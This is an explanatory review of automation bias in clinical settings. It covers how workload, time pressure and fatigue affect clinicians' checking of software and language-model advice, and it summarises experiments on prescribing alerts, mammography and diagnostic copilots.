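# Cognitive load, fatigue and deference to automated advice in clinical settings

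## Automated advice in clinical work and what deference to it means

Automated advice is any recommendation, classification, alert or drafted text that software gives a clinician. It may come from a simple rule, such as one that warns a doctor who orders penicillin for a patient allergic to it, or from a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers in ordinary prose. Both kinds of software make mistakes, so hospitals expect doctors and nurses to check the output, which takes time and attention. A common worry is that overloaded, hurried, interrupted or tired clinicians will therefore accept advice they should reject.

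Suppose a general practitioner is seeing the last patient of a long day, a 28-year-old woman with oval red patches across her chest, back and limbs. She has been camping, remembers several insect bites, and has had a week of headache, fever and aches. The doctor diagnoses Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that ticks carry, and the prescribing software recommends the antibiotic doxycycline, with the dose and number of capsules already filled in. Doxycycline is a usual treatment for Lyme disease but is unsuitable in pregnancy. The patient is five months pregnant, as noted in the last line of her record, so the right choice is amoxicillin.

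The patient in this example comes from a real study, though the long day is invented. In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) gave 26 British general practitioners twenty written cases of this sort. The doctors chose a prescription, saw a recommendation from simulated software, and could then change their choice. Goddard deliberately made 30% of the recommendations wrong and told the doctors only that some might be incorrect.

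Checking advice means comparing it with independent evidence, so rereading the recommendation is not a check, however carefully the doctor does it. In this case, the doctor could check by reading the record to its end or looking up doxycycline in a drug reference.

### The advice clinicians now receive

Software that gives patient-specific advice at the time of a decision is called clinical decision support. Its most familiar form is the alert, a message that appears when an order breaks a rule about doses, allergies or drug interactions. Image-reading software marks suspected tumours on a mammogram or polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Risk scores use the patient's record to estimate the likelihood of a bad event such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Language models that answer clinical questions have appeared in the last few years, as have tools that draft visit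 notes, discharge instructions and replies to patients.

A clinician who signs a drafted visit note adopts its claims about what the patient has and what should happen next, so the draft is a form of advice even though it may not look like one.

All of these are now in common use, at least in the United States, where the data are best. The regulator's list of authorised AI devices had passed 1,300 by December 2025, and 1,039 of them were for imaging, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). The health department's technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI, the kind that produces risk scores, in their record systems in 2024. Nearly two-thirds of hospitals that use Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, have adopted "ambient" AI, which drafts notes from the conversation in the consulting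 room. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) also found that uptake was higher in hospitals with higher workloads, where staff may have the least time to check the drafts.

Language models have spread fastest. One of them, OpenEvidence, answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study in which OpenEvidence's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the 270 million queries in the study concerned clinical decisions, mostly about treatment, and clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty. Asking about unfamiliar matters is a sensible use of a reference tool, but it is also when clinicians have the least independent knowledge to help them recognize a wrong answer.

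Survey results are less consistent, partly because surveys count different things. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The association's headline figure of 81% includes another 9% who were unsure what their practice offered.) The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%. Some 28% used AI to document visits, codes or charts, 19% to draft replies to patients, and only 17% to help with diagnosis. Doximity, an online network for doctors, reported in its *2026 AI Report* (2026) that use in clinical practice rose from 47% in spring 2025 to 63% the following winter. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported that more than half of the physicians in a newer Doximity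 survey were using AI every day by November 2026. Far fewer surveys include nurses. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 44% of nurses and 52% of doctors use generative AI daily, though the company sells clinical software and has an interest in the result.

Much of this advice differs in kind from what older instruments supplied. A laboratory analyser gives a potassium level, and the doctor decides what it means. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that AI systems supply the interpretation itself, which enters directly into the doctor's deliberation. To check an interpretation, the doctor has to redo some of the thinking the tool was meant to save.

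### Deference, justified reliance and error

Deference means adopting automated advice without checking it, or against one's own evidence, whether or not the advice is right. A doctor who accepted doxycycline for the woman with Lyme disease without reading to the end of her record would have deferred just as much if she had not been pregnant, even though the prescription would then have been fine.

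Clinicians are meant to defer to a good tool to some extent, so deference is not in itself a mistake. In a Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez reviews, radiologists who read mammograms with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard two human readers, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that were diagnosed between screening rounds were no more frequent with AI support.

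Even a sensible policy of deferring to a tool produces errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and a doctor 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases they will disagree 34 times, with the tool right in 27 and the doctor in 7. A doctor who always defers will get 20 more answers right than one who never does, but will also replace a right answer with a wrong one 7 times.

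Researchers call each of those seven a *negative consultation*, in which wrong advice changes a clinician's correct judgement to a wrong one. The 27 changes in the other direction are *positive consultations*. Goddard's doctors made both kinds of change, more often from wrong to correct.

Whether reliance is justified therefore depends on how good the tool is at this kind of case, how good the clinician is without it, and whether a check the clinician has time for would pick out the cases where the tool is wrong. Relying on the software for the Lyme prescription was unjustified because, even if the software were right nineteen times in twenty, reading one more line of the record would have exposed this error. Sánchez calls the desirable habit calibrated reliance, in which the clinician forms a view first, treats the software's output as one piece of evidence, and looks into any disagreement.

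Clinicians can also rely too little on an aid. *Disuse* means ignoring it, or never opening it, when it would have helped. Sánchez also reviews a trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. It is unclear from the scores why physicians with access did so much worse than the model alone, but too much deference is an unlikely explanation.

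*Automation bias* is deference that produces errors because the advice, or the absence of an alert, replaces the clinician's own search for information. The term comes from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) traces the standard definition to a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, who described automated cues serving as a mental shortcut, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

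Acting on wrong advice, as the doctor would by prescribing the doxycycline, is a *commission error*. Missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an *omission error*. For example, the doctor might think of doxycycline unprompted, and the software, which normally warns about drugs in pregnancy, might show no warning because nobody entered the pregnancy in the right field. If the doctor takes the missing warning to mean the drug is safe, the patient gets the same wrong drug. Omission errors are harder for the clinician to notice because there is nothing on the screen to question.

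*Automation complacency*, a related idea, is too little monitoring of an automated system, typically while other tasks compete for attention. It describes how someone monitors a system over time, whereas automation bias concerns a particular decision that goes wrong. A nurse who stops checking a reliable infusion pump is already complacent, even though no error follows until the pump fails.

### Weak and strong automation bias

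Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows the system without consulting available evidence that contradicts it, as when a doctor prescribes the doxycycline without reading the last line of the record. In strong automation bias, the person has attended to the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. A doctor would show this if they read the last line, remembered that doxycycline is a problem in pregnancy, and still prescribed it, assuming the software must have taken this into account.

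The distinction matters for workload because the two forms seem to have different causes. Weak bias fits an explanation from mental economy, in which people avoid effort where they can and accepting a recommendation takes less effort than testing it. Strong bias fits an explanation from excessive trust, since the doctor has already made the effort to check but discounts the result. More time and sleep should help a doctor who did not check, but it is much less clear that they would help one who checked and still deferred. Earlier experiments by Skitka and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, are consistent with this. People's belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether they complied when contrary information was in plain view, while attention and effort mattered more when the information was harder to get.

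Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a doctor's low confidence in her own judgement does not settle whether her trust in a machine is well placed, which depends on whether that trust matches what the system can actually do. This answers the objection that strong bias may not exist because a doctor who gives way may simply have, reasonably, more confidence in the machine's judgement than in her own. Their example is a loan officer who thinks a gig worker creditworthy and knows that the scoring system learned from data with few gig workers in it, but still lets the system's high-risk label decide. They also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people judged whether a partner in a game would cooperate. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated anyway, but 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from AI.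 Advice labelled as coming from a human expert made no significant difference.

This is a good answer for the loan officer, who has a specific reason to distrust the system in the case at hand. It is weaker for a doctor who has no such reason and whose tool is better than she is. As the invented numbers showed, she will have negative consultations even if she follows the best policy available to her. Experiments therefore need to count helpful switches as well as harmful ones to distinguish bias from a good policy that sometimes leads to errors.

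Jovchevski and colleagues also suggest that errors made under an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias, because evidence that a person has no practical chance of consulting is not really accessible. This is attractive as a view about blame, since a doctor who misses evidence with two minutes per patient is not negligent in the way that a doctor who misses it with twenty is. But anyone asking whether workload *causes* these errors must still count them as automation bias when the workload is high. It is better to use "automation bias" for the error and to decide separately who was at fault.

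Clinicians also do not always believe the advice they defer to. Jovchevski and colleagues mention NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. Physicians who prescribe outside its recommendations may be flagged as overprescribers, which can threaten their reputations and even their licences. A doctor who complies to avoid being flagged may have checked the advice and thought it wrong.

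### The argument from load to error

The claim that busy or tired clinicians accept bad advice combines several conditions that should be defined separately. *Cognitive load* is the demand a task places on working memory and attention, relative to what the person has available. *Time pressure* is having less time for a decision than one would otherwise take. *Fatigue* is reduced capacity or willingness to exert effort after sleep loss, long work or repeated decisions. A rested surgeon in an emergency is under time pressure without being fatigued, while a radiologist at the end of a quiet night shift may be fatigued without being under time pressure. Interruptions, which make a clinician switch tasks, can both add to cognitive load and take up time.

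With those terms in place, the argument has five premises:

1. Checking automated advice costs time and attention.
2. Workload, time pressure, interruptions and fatigue reduce the time and attention a clinician has available.
3. Clinicians with less available check less and accept more of the advice.
4. Some of what they accept is wrong, so errors rise.
5. Confident advice speeds this up, because accepting it ends the effort.

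Any of these plausible assumptions can be false even if the others are true. Checking sometimes takes almost no time, as with the pregnancy on the last line, and sometimes takes longer than making the decision unaided, so a busy clinician may have time for some checks but not others. A clinician short of time may also keep checking and give up something else, such as a break or going home on time.

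The step from less capacity to more acceptance seems the weakest, because ignoring the software also saves effort. If a doctor has already typed "amoxicillin" when the software recommends something else, the quickest way to finish is to leave the entry as it is. Alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to alerts after seeing many of little value, is a form of this. Load might therefore make clinicians more likely to accept advice or more likely to ignore it, depending on which takes fewer steps.

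Accepting more automated advice does not necessarily lead to more errors. Tiredness affects a doctor's judgement but not the software's output, so a tired doctor may do better by relying on a good tool more than a rested doctor would. Confident wording might also make some clinicians suspicious. The argument does not need its last premise, about confident wording, because the first four, all of which it needs, already lead from cognitive load to error.

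Testing whether workload makes clinicians defer more to automated advice requires comparing how they respond to the same advice under heavier and lighter load. Showing that they follow wrong advice on a busy ward is not enough, because they might also follow it when nothing else competes for their attention. Jovchevski and colleagues note a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people who had only a single task to do, such as reading an electrocardiogram.

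## What it costs to check a recommendation

The worry about overloaded clinicians assumes that checking a recommendation takes time and attention. The amount varies widely. The doctor treating the woman with Lyme disease could have caught the software's mistake by reading one more line of the record. A doctor checking a paragraph of diagnostic reasoning from a language model may have to reread the chart, look up a study and think the case through again.

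### The steps of a check

A complete check has five steps: noticing that one is needed, finding independent evidence, comparing it with the advice, resolving any conflict, and acting on the disagreement or recording it.

Noticing takes almost no time, but the doctor can easily leave it out because nothing on her screen suggests that doxycycline is a bad choice. Automated advice can make noticing harder by drawing attention to what the software suggests. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts marked and labelled passages of text, and some of the experts had machine suggestions to review. Those experts judged the suggestions fairly well, but the median expert among them found only 58% of the passages that the software had not suggested, compared with 74% for the median expert without suggestions.

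The effort of finding evidence depends mostly on where it is. It may be on the same screen, in another program, or in the records of a hospital the doctor has to phone. The doctor then needs enough knowledge to compare the evidence with the advice. The words "five months pregnant" help a doctor check a recommendation for doxycycline only if the doctor knows, or looks up, that the drug is unsuitable in pregnancy.

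Most checks end there, because the evidence and the advice agree. When they conflict, the doctor has to work out which is wrong. For instance, the software would be right if the note about the pregnancy were two years old. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) argues that developers have largely overlooked the time and effort it takes to reconcile such conflicts, even though advice can improve an expert's judgement only when it contradicts that judgement. Advice therefore takes the most work in the cases where it is useful. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, health professionals who received a model's recommendation with an explanation thought for longer when they disagreed with the recommendation.

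Finally, overriding the recommendation takes more work than accepting it. The doctor must delete the prescription the software filled in, find amoxicillin, and enter the dose and number of capsules herself. Some systems also require prescribers to type a reason before dismissing an alert.

### Four kinds of advice

A drug-interaction alert is fairly quick to check. It identifies the drugs and the problem, so the prescriber can usually settle the general question with a drug reference. She may still need the record to find out whether the patient is taking the second drug at all. But the number of alerts makes it hard to check them all. Baysari (2019) describes watching doctors prescribe on ward rounds, where about half of all medication orders set off at least one alert and the doctors rarely read them. A doctor who writes 40 orders a day would spend 40 minutes checking alerts if half the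 orders triggered one and each lookup took two minutes.

A marked region on an image takes even less effort to check, since the evidence is right under the mark. Pharmacists do a similar task when they compare a photograph of a filled medicine bottle with a reference picture of the pill. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai tracked the eyes of 30 pharmacists as each checked 200 bottles, half of them with AI help. The pharmacists gave 19–26% of their glances to the AI's output but looked at the photograph of the bottle as often as before, and unhelpful advice made them study the original images for longer. People evidently still check quite well when it takes only a glance. On a mammogram, however, the absence of marks also suggests that the rest of the image is clear. To check that, the radiologist has to read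 the whole image, just as she did before she had the software.

Risk scores are harder to check. A sepsis score may combine dozens of measurements in a calculation nobody can repeat at the bedside, so the clinician has to compare it with her own estimate, which she forms by examining the patient and reading the recent results. *Deciding with the machine*, a commentary on nursing, gives the hypothetical example of a ward nurse who receives her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she finds stable on examination. Each check requires a visit to the bedside. Even then the result may be unclear, because a stated risk of 20% can be accurate even if the patient never develops sepsis.

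Machine-written reasoning usually takes the most work to check, because one paragraph can contain many separate claims. Suppose it states six facts from the chart and two from the medical literature. At 30 seconds for each chart fact and two minutes for each claim from the literature, checking takes seven minutes, and the doctor still has to decide whether the conclusion follows. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, there is a 15% chance that at least one of the eight is wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician who hands recall or synthesis to an AI system still has to judge whether its reasoning is adequate and applies to this patient. To judge that, she needs much of the same knowledge she would need to do the reasoning herself.

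### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost:

**p × d × L > c**

Here *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check will find a mistake if there is one, *L* is the loss avoided by finding it, and *c* is the effort the check takes. *L* and *c* must be in the same unit, such as minutes. If *L* is 600 minutes, preventing the harm is worth ten hours of the doctor's working time.

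Suppose that software is wrong in 2% of its recommendations, a check takes 3 minutes and finds 70% of the mistakes, and each mistake does 600 minutes' worth of harm. The expected benefit of a check is 0.02 × 0.7 × 600 = 8.4 minutes, almost three times the time the check takes, so the doctor should check.

Now suppose a queue builds up in the waiting room, and each minute becomes three times as valuable because other patients need it. The time spent checking is now worth 9 ordinary minutes, slightly more than the benefit. If the doctor also reads hastily and finds only 40% of mistakes, the benefit falls to 4.8 minutes, about half the value of the time spent. The harm from a wrong drug stays at 600, because the queue doesn't affect it.

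| Situation (invented numbers) | p | d | Expected benefit, in minutes | Cost, in minutes | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet clinic | 0.02 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 3 | Yes |
| Quiet clinic, hasty check | 0.02 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 3 | Yes |
| Queue | 0.02 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 9 | No, narrowly |
| Queue, hasty check | 0.02 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 9 | No |
| Quiet clinic, better software | 0.007 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 3 | No, narrowly |

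The last row shows that more reliable software weakens the case for checking even when the doctor has plenty of time. As a result, slightly more patients can get the wrong drug after the software improves. Over 1,000 recommendations, the original software makes 20 mistakes. A doctor who always checks will catch 14 of them, so 6 reach patients. The better software makes only 7 mistakes, but the doctor no longer has good reason to check, so all 7 reach patients. Not checking saves the clinic 3,000 minutes, which may do more good elsewhere.

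The rule leaves out the harm that can result when a check leads the doctor to reject good advice. Because most advice is good, even a small rate of false alarms matters. If checking led the doctor in the quiet clinic to reject 1% of good recommendations, at a loss of 300 minutes each, the benefit would fall from 8.4 minutes to about 5.5.

Doctors don't explicitly calculate whether a recommendation is worth checking, but the effort and benefit of checking may still influence them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people over-rely on AI as a strategic choice, weighing the effort of engaging with a task against what they gain from getting it right. On this view, an explanation from the AI helps only if it makes checking easier, and we would expect clinicians to check less when they are busy, even if they remain as conscientious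 as ever.

### Reasonable and unreasonable shortcuts

Clinicians can't check every recommendation, so skipping a check is often reasonable, most clearly when the advice is routine, a mistake would do little harm or be noticed quickly, and the evidence would take a long time to find. Poor decisions about whether to check usually come from misjudging one of these four factors.

Clinicians can easily get *p* wrong by using the software's average error rate when they have reason to think this case is different. The clinician's own opinion is an easy source of such reasons, if she forms it before she sees the advice. In the earlier invented example of 100 cases, the software was wrong in 7 of the 34 cases where it disagreed with the clinician, or 21%, and in 3 of the 66 where they agreed, or about 5%. A check is therefore more than four times as valuable when they disagree as when they agree.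 *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise measures reliance only in disagreements, as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation instead of her own.

Agreement between a doctor and the software is less reassuring in practice than it appears from these numbers, because people and software often make the same mistakes for the same reasons. A doctor who thinks of doxycycline as soon as she sees the rash will agree with the software, though neither has taken account of the pregnancy. Even when they agree, a check is worthwhile because reading to the end of the record takes seconds and would almost certainly expose the problem, and the harm could be serious. Even if a queue made her time ten times as valuable, that would hardly justify skipping the check.

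Experience can also mislead a clinician about *p*. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or spend extra effort verifying it. They choose based on how reliable they think the AI is, and revise that belief when they see the outcome. In medicine, the person who made the decision often learns the outcome late or never. If a patient goes to another clinic with a side effect, the general practitioner who accepted the software's recommended prescription may count it as a success. The simulated users also imitate each other, and are more inclined to accept an answer unchecked when their neighbours have just done so.

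The rule also involves a conflict of interest. A check makes the clinician go home later or fall further behind, but the patient bears most of the loss if the clinician skips it. A tired doctor who gives too much weight to her own time may decide that very few checks are worthwhile.

### What prescribers looked up

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, measured how much people check when software helps them. They had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees prescribe from lists of drugs for fictional patients on a simulated system. Each list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient, and the students had to prescribe everything else. The system had a built-in drug reference and logged when students opened it and for how long. The researchers warned the students that the system's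 alerts could be wrong and told them to trust the reference if the two conflicted.

Each student worked through six cases: two without alerts, two with correct alerts and two with faulty ones. In the cases with faulty alerts, the software gave no warning about a dangerous drug and warned against a harmless one. A student could make an omission error by prescribing the dangerous drug, a commission error by leaving out the harmless one, or both.

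Students opened the reference at least once in about two-thirds of the cases. In those cases, they spent 34% of their time reading it when they had no alerts, 27% when the alerts were faulty and 18% when the alerts were correct. The researchers compared each student's behavior across conditions and balanced the cases between them, so there is little doubt that the alerts caused the drop in reading share.

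The log also showed whether students had opened the page on the dangerous drug. They did so in 47% of cases without alerts and 44% with correct alerts, but only 15% with faulty ones. Students with faulty alerts were still checking, since they opened the page on the harmless drug 49% of the time. They seem to have mostly checked what the software pointed to, which didn't help them find a danger it had missed.

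Errors followed the same pattern. Students prescribed the dangerous drug in 47% of cases without alerts, 8% with correct alerts and 77% with faulty ones. When the alerts were faulty, they made this error 83% of the time if they had not opened the relevant page and 46% if they had. The percentages for wrongly leaving out the harmless drug were identical.

Lyell and colleagues think reduced checking very likely caused some of the errors, and this seems right. But students chose whether to open the page, and those who did may already have been more suspicious or better informed. Missed lookups also cannot explain the whole effect. If students with faulty alerts had opened the page as often as students without alerts, and the error rates among those who opened it and those who didn't had stayed the same, they would still have prescribed the dangerous drug about 65% of the time, well above 47%.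 The missing alert seems to have also made students less likely to spot the danger from their own knowledge.

The study also included short cases with three drugs and long ones with eight. Students spent 34% of their time on the reference in short cases and 20% in long ones. Long cases took about twice as long, so students read the reference for roughly a minute in both, but in long cases that minute covered many more drugs. They had no time limit, so they could have read for longer.

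The results may not fully apply to experienced doctors, who know many common dangers by heart and have less need of a reference. The software was also much worse than anything a hospital would knowingly buy, because it was faulty in half the cases where it gave alerts. This made checking clearly worthwhile in the experiment, but the students could not have known that in advance.

### Verification complexity

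Students in that experiment could check a drug by opening one page. Many checks take longer, and Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, proposed that this difference helps explain where automation bias occurs. Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, give their definition: verification complexity is the number of steps needed to check whether the software's output is correct, where a step means acquiring, transforming, interpreting or using information. For example, a nurse checking a recommended dose for a child might take four steps: find the child's weight, find the recommended dose per kilogram, multiply the two, and decide whether the result is close enough to the software's figure.

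Lyell and Coiera screened 890 papers and kept 40, only six of them from health care. They rated how complex each task was to verify. The single tasks in which they found automation bias typically involved diagnosis and were complex to verify. This is suggestive, but the tasks differed in many other ways, and few of the studies tested whether people made more errors with the software than without it. Counting steps is also a crude measure of effort, since a glance at the screen and a call to another hospital each count as one step.

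Comparing shorter and longer checks within one experiment gives cleaner evidence. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, 42 of the students received a diagnosis from an automated aid, and the other 14 worked without one. As side tasks, all 56 recorded carbon dioxide levels every minute and clicked on an icon whenever it appeared. Students could check a diagnosis by clicking on gauges that were otherwise hidden. Those with the aid took 97.6% of the necessary readings when a check needed two, 93.1% when it needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened. The decline was small in these students, who had just been trained to make the checks.

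Hondrich and Ruschemeier add that checking depends on the user and the circumstances as well as the system, and that the weakest of the three sets the limit. This seems too strict as a general rule, because extra time can make up for extra steps. But it does hold in some cases, such as when a clinician lacks the knowledge to recognise the contrary evidence. No amount of time will help her check the claim, because *d* is close to zero.

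### Looking without seeing

The same simulation showed that a complete check can fail too. After the aid had diagnosed 18 faults correctly, Manzey and colleagues made it give a wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 accepted this diagnosis, even though 11 of them had opened every reading needed to rule it out. Only one of the 14 students without the aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

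Students who caught the mistake spent much longer on each reading once the numbers stopped fitting the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer per reading than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues think these students were still checking the readings but had stopped attending to what they saw. They compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation, because the students had passed a test on the system and the readings plainly contradicted the aid.

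Reading times are indirect evidence, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students. This time they stopped the simulation after the wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had looked at and what it showed. The results suggested that people follow wrong advice because they check incompletely, look at the contrary evidence without taking it in, or see the contradiction and discount it. The distinction between weak and strong automation bias covers only the first and last of these. Someone who looks at the evidence without taking it in has consulted it, unlike a person with weak bias, but hasn't knowingly discounted it, unlike a person with strong bias.

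Something similar may explain why 46% of the medical students prescribed the dangerous drug after opening the page that warned against it, although some may have misread the page or missed a detail about the patient. Either way, a hospital cannot tell from its logs whether staff are checking properly, because a record of opened pages doesn't distinguish a doctor who read the page from one who glanced at it.

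### Rare errors and vigilance

It is hard to sustain this kind of attention when checking almost never finds a problem. Manzey and colleagues describe a loop in which each correct diagnosis by the aid increases people's trust in it, so they put less effort into checking, and when nothing bad happens, they check even less. In their first experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, though they continued to open more than 90% of the essential ones. This was efficient and did no harm until the aid made a mistake.

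In the second experiment, seeing the aid fail changed students' behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did, and in the opposite direction. In earlier studies with the same kind of simulation, which Manzey and colleagues review, people who had never seen the aid fail in training were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checking.

Clinicians get little of this experience from very reliable software. A doctor who receives 30 recommendations a day will meet a mistake about every other day if the software is wrong 2% of the time. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, she will meet one about every 33 working days, and may not notice it. Reliability therefore reduces the value of a check, both because there are fewer mistakes to find and because the person checking becomes less likely to find them.

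This is not a reason to prefer worse software. If a program is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and nobody checks, one mistake reaches a patient, which is better than the six that got past a careful doctor in the earlier example. The difficult case is software that is good enough for people to stop paying attention but still makes enough serious mistakes for attention to matter.

### The cost of disagreeing

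The last step of a check, acting on a disagreement or recording it, takes effort of its own. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when this step takes more effort. Their experiment, cited in the International AI Safety Report 2026, had 2,784 participants, who were online workers in the United States and were not recruited as clinicians. They looked at ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect, so for them disagreeing took more work than agreeing.

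Participants who had to supply the right figure disagreed with the AI less often. They accepted more of its wrong figures, as expected if effort discourages disagreement, but they also rejected fewer of its correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. One explanation is that looking for the right figure made people test their doubts, and some found that the AI's figure was correct. Requiring a reason for every override in a prescribing system might have the same mixed effect, though whether it helped overall would depend on how often the alerts were right and how much harm each kind of mistake did.

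Early AI errors made no difference here, unlike in the life-support simulation. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and participants treated the remaining seven in much the same way. In the simulation, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, but here participants who missed the early mistakes had no reason to become suspicious.

A bonus for the most accurate participants had no effect either, but it was only 75 pence and only the top tenth could win it, so this is weak evidence about motivation. The kinds of mistake participants missed, however, suggest that effort was not the main limit. They caught 82% of figures with altered digits and 77% of those copied from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of mistakes they could recognise only by applying the rules for counting emissions, which were at the bottom of every screen. The difficulty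 with these mistakes was understanding the evidence, so more time would help only if people used it to work out what the rules meant.

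## How often clinicians follow wrong advice

In published studies, clinicians whose workload has not been increased follow wrong advice at rates from about 5% to well over half. These rates provide a baseline for judging whether a heavy workload makes clinicians accept more bad advice. Much of the spread comes from what researchers counted and what they compared it with, so the rates make sense only alongside the study designs.

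### The early estimates

Before running her prescribing experiment, Goddard reviewed the existing research and found four studies in which clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after using a computer aid. Most of these researchers were studying something else and reported the figure in passing, without a control group. In the study with the highest rate, physicians looked up answers in electronic resources they chose themselves, so some of these errors could have come from misreading a page rather than following a bad recommendation.

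These percentages are of all cases, including those in which the aid was right. Goddard notes that researchers rarely reported how often their aids were wrong, which makes the range hard to interpret. For example, if an aid were wrong in 20% of cases and clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of all cases, they would have done so in 35% of the cases with wrong advice.

In her own experiment, the rate depends on which cases are counted. The 26 general practitioners changed a right prescription to a wrong one 27 times, which is 5.2% of all 520 cases but 17.3% of the 156 cases that came with wrong advice. Doctors could make this error only when their first answer was right, which it was about half the time. If that held for the cases with wrong advice too, they gave up roughly one right answer in three.

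Goddard's review is also the source of the estimate that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms, with a margin of error from 11% to 44%. She pooled four older studies that compared clinicians who had faulty computer output with clinicians who did not. Those with faulty output made wrong decisions in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for the others, an absolute increase of about 12 percentage points.

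Three of the four studies concerned electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. In one, 17 of the 56 junior doctors who saw a wrong computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of the 49 who saw only the tracing. The fourth study is less relevant here because it tested whether nurses noticed mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten drug orders, and neither group was using advice to make a decision.

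*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease, cites a study of patient care in which clinicians accepted a computer's false electrocardiogram diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the patient received unnecessary drugs as a result.

### Planted mistakes on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported far higher rates. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had made up, but the radiologists believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

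| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop from one column to the next may overstate the harm done by wrong advice. The radiologists never rated these mammograms without suggestions, so part of the drop may be help they got from the right ones. Suppose inexperienced radiologists would rate 60% correctly on their own. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, and right ones would have raised it by 20.

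Sánchez points out that systems in clinical use are wrong much less often than this one, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists can be swayed, but not how much this happens in routine screening. He also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, so at least some of what looks like deference to machines may be deference to advice in general.

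### Doctors who could not see the advice

To measure how much harm wrong advice does, researchers need to know what clinicians would have decided without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) included this comparison in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, which the doctors could see in 140 randomly chosen consultations but were hidden from them in the other 120.

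The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of those (57%). The suggestion was also wrong in 47 consultations where it was hidden from the doctor, and the doctor made the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of those (40%). The 57% therefore probably overstates how often doctors followed wrong advice, since some would have made the same diagnosis without seeing it.

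At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway. Seeing the advice might explain the other 8 or so, which are 6% of all consultations with visible advice.

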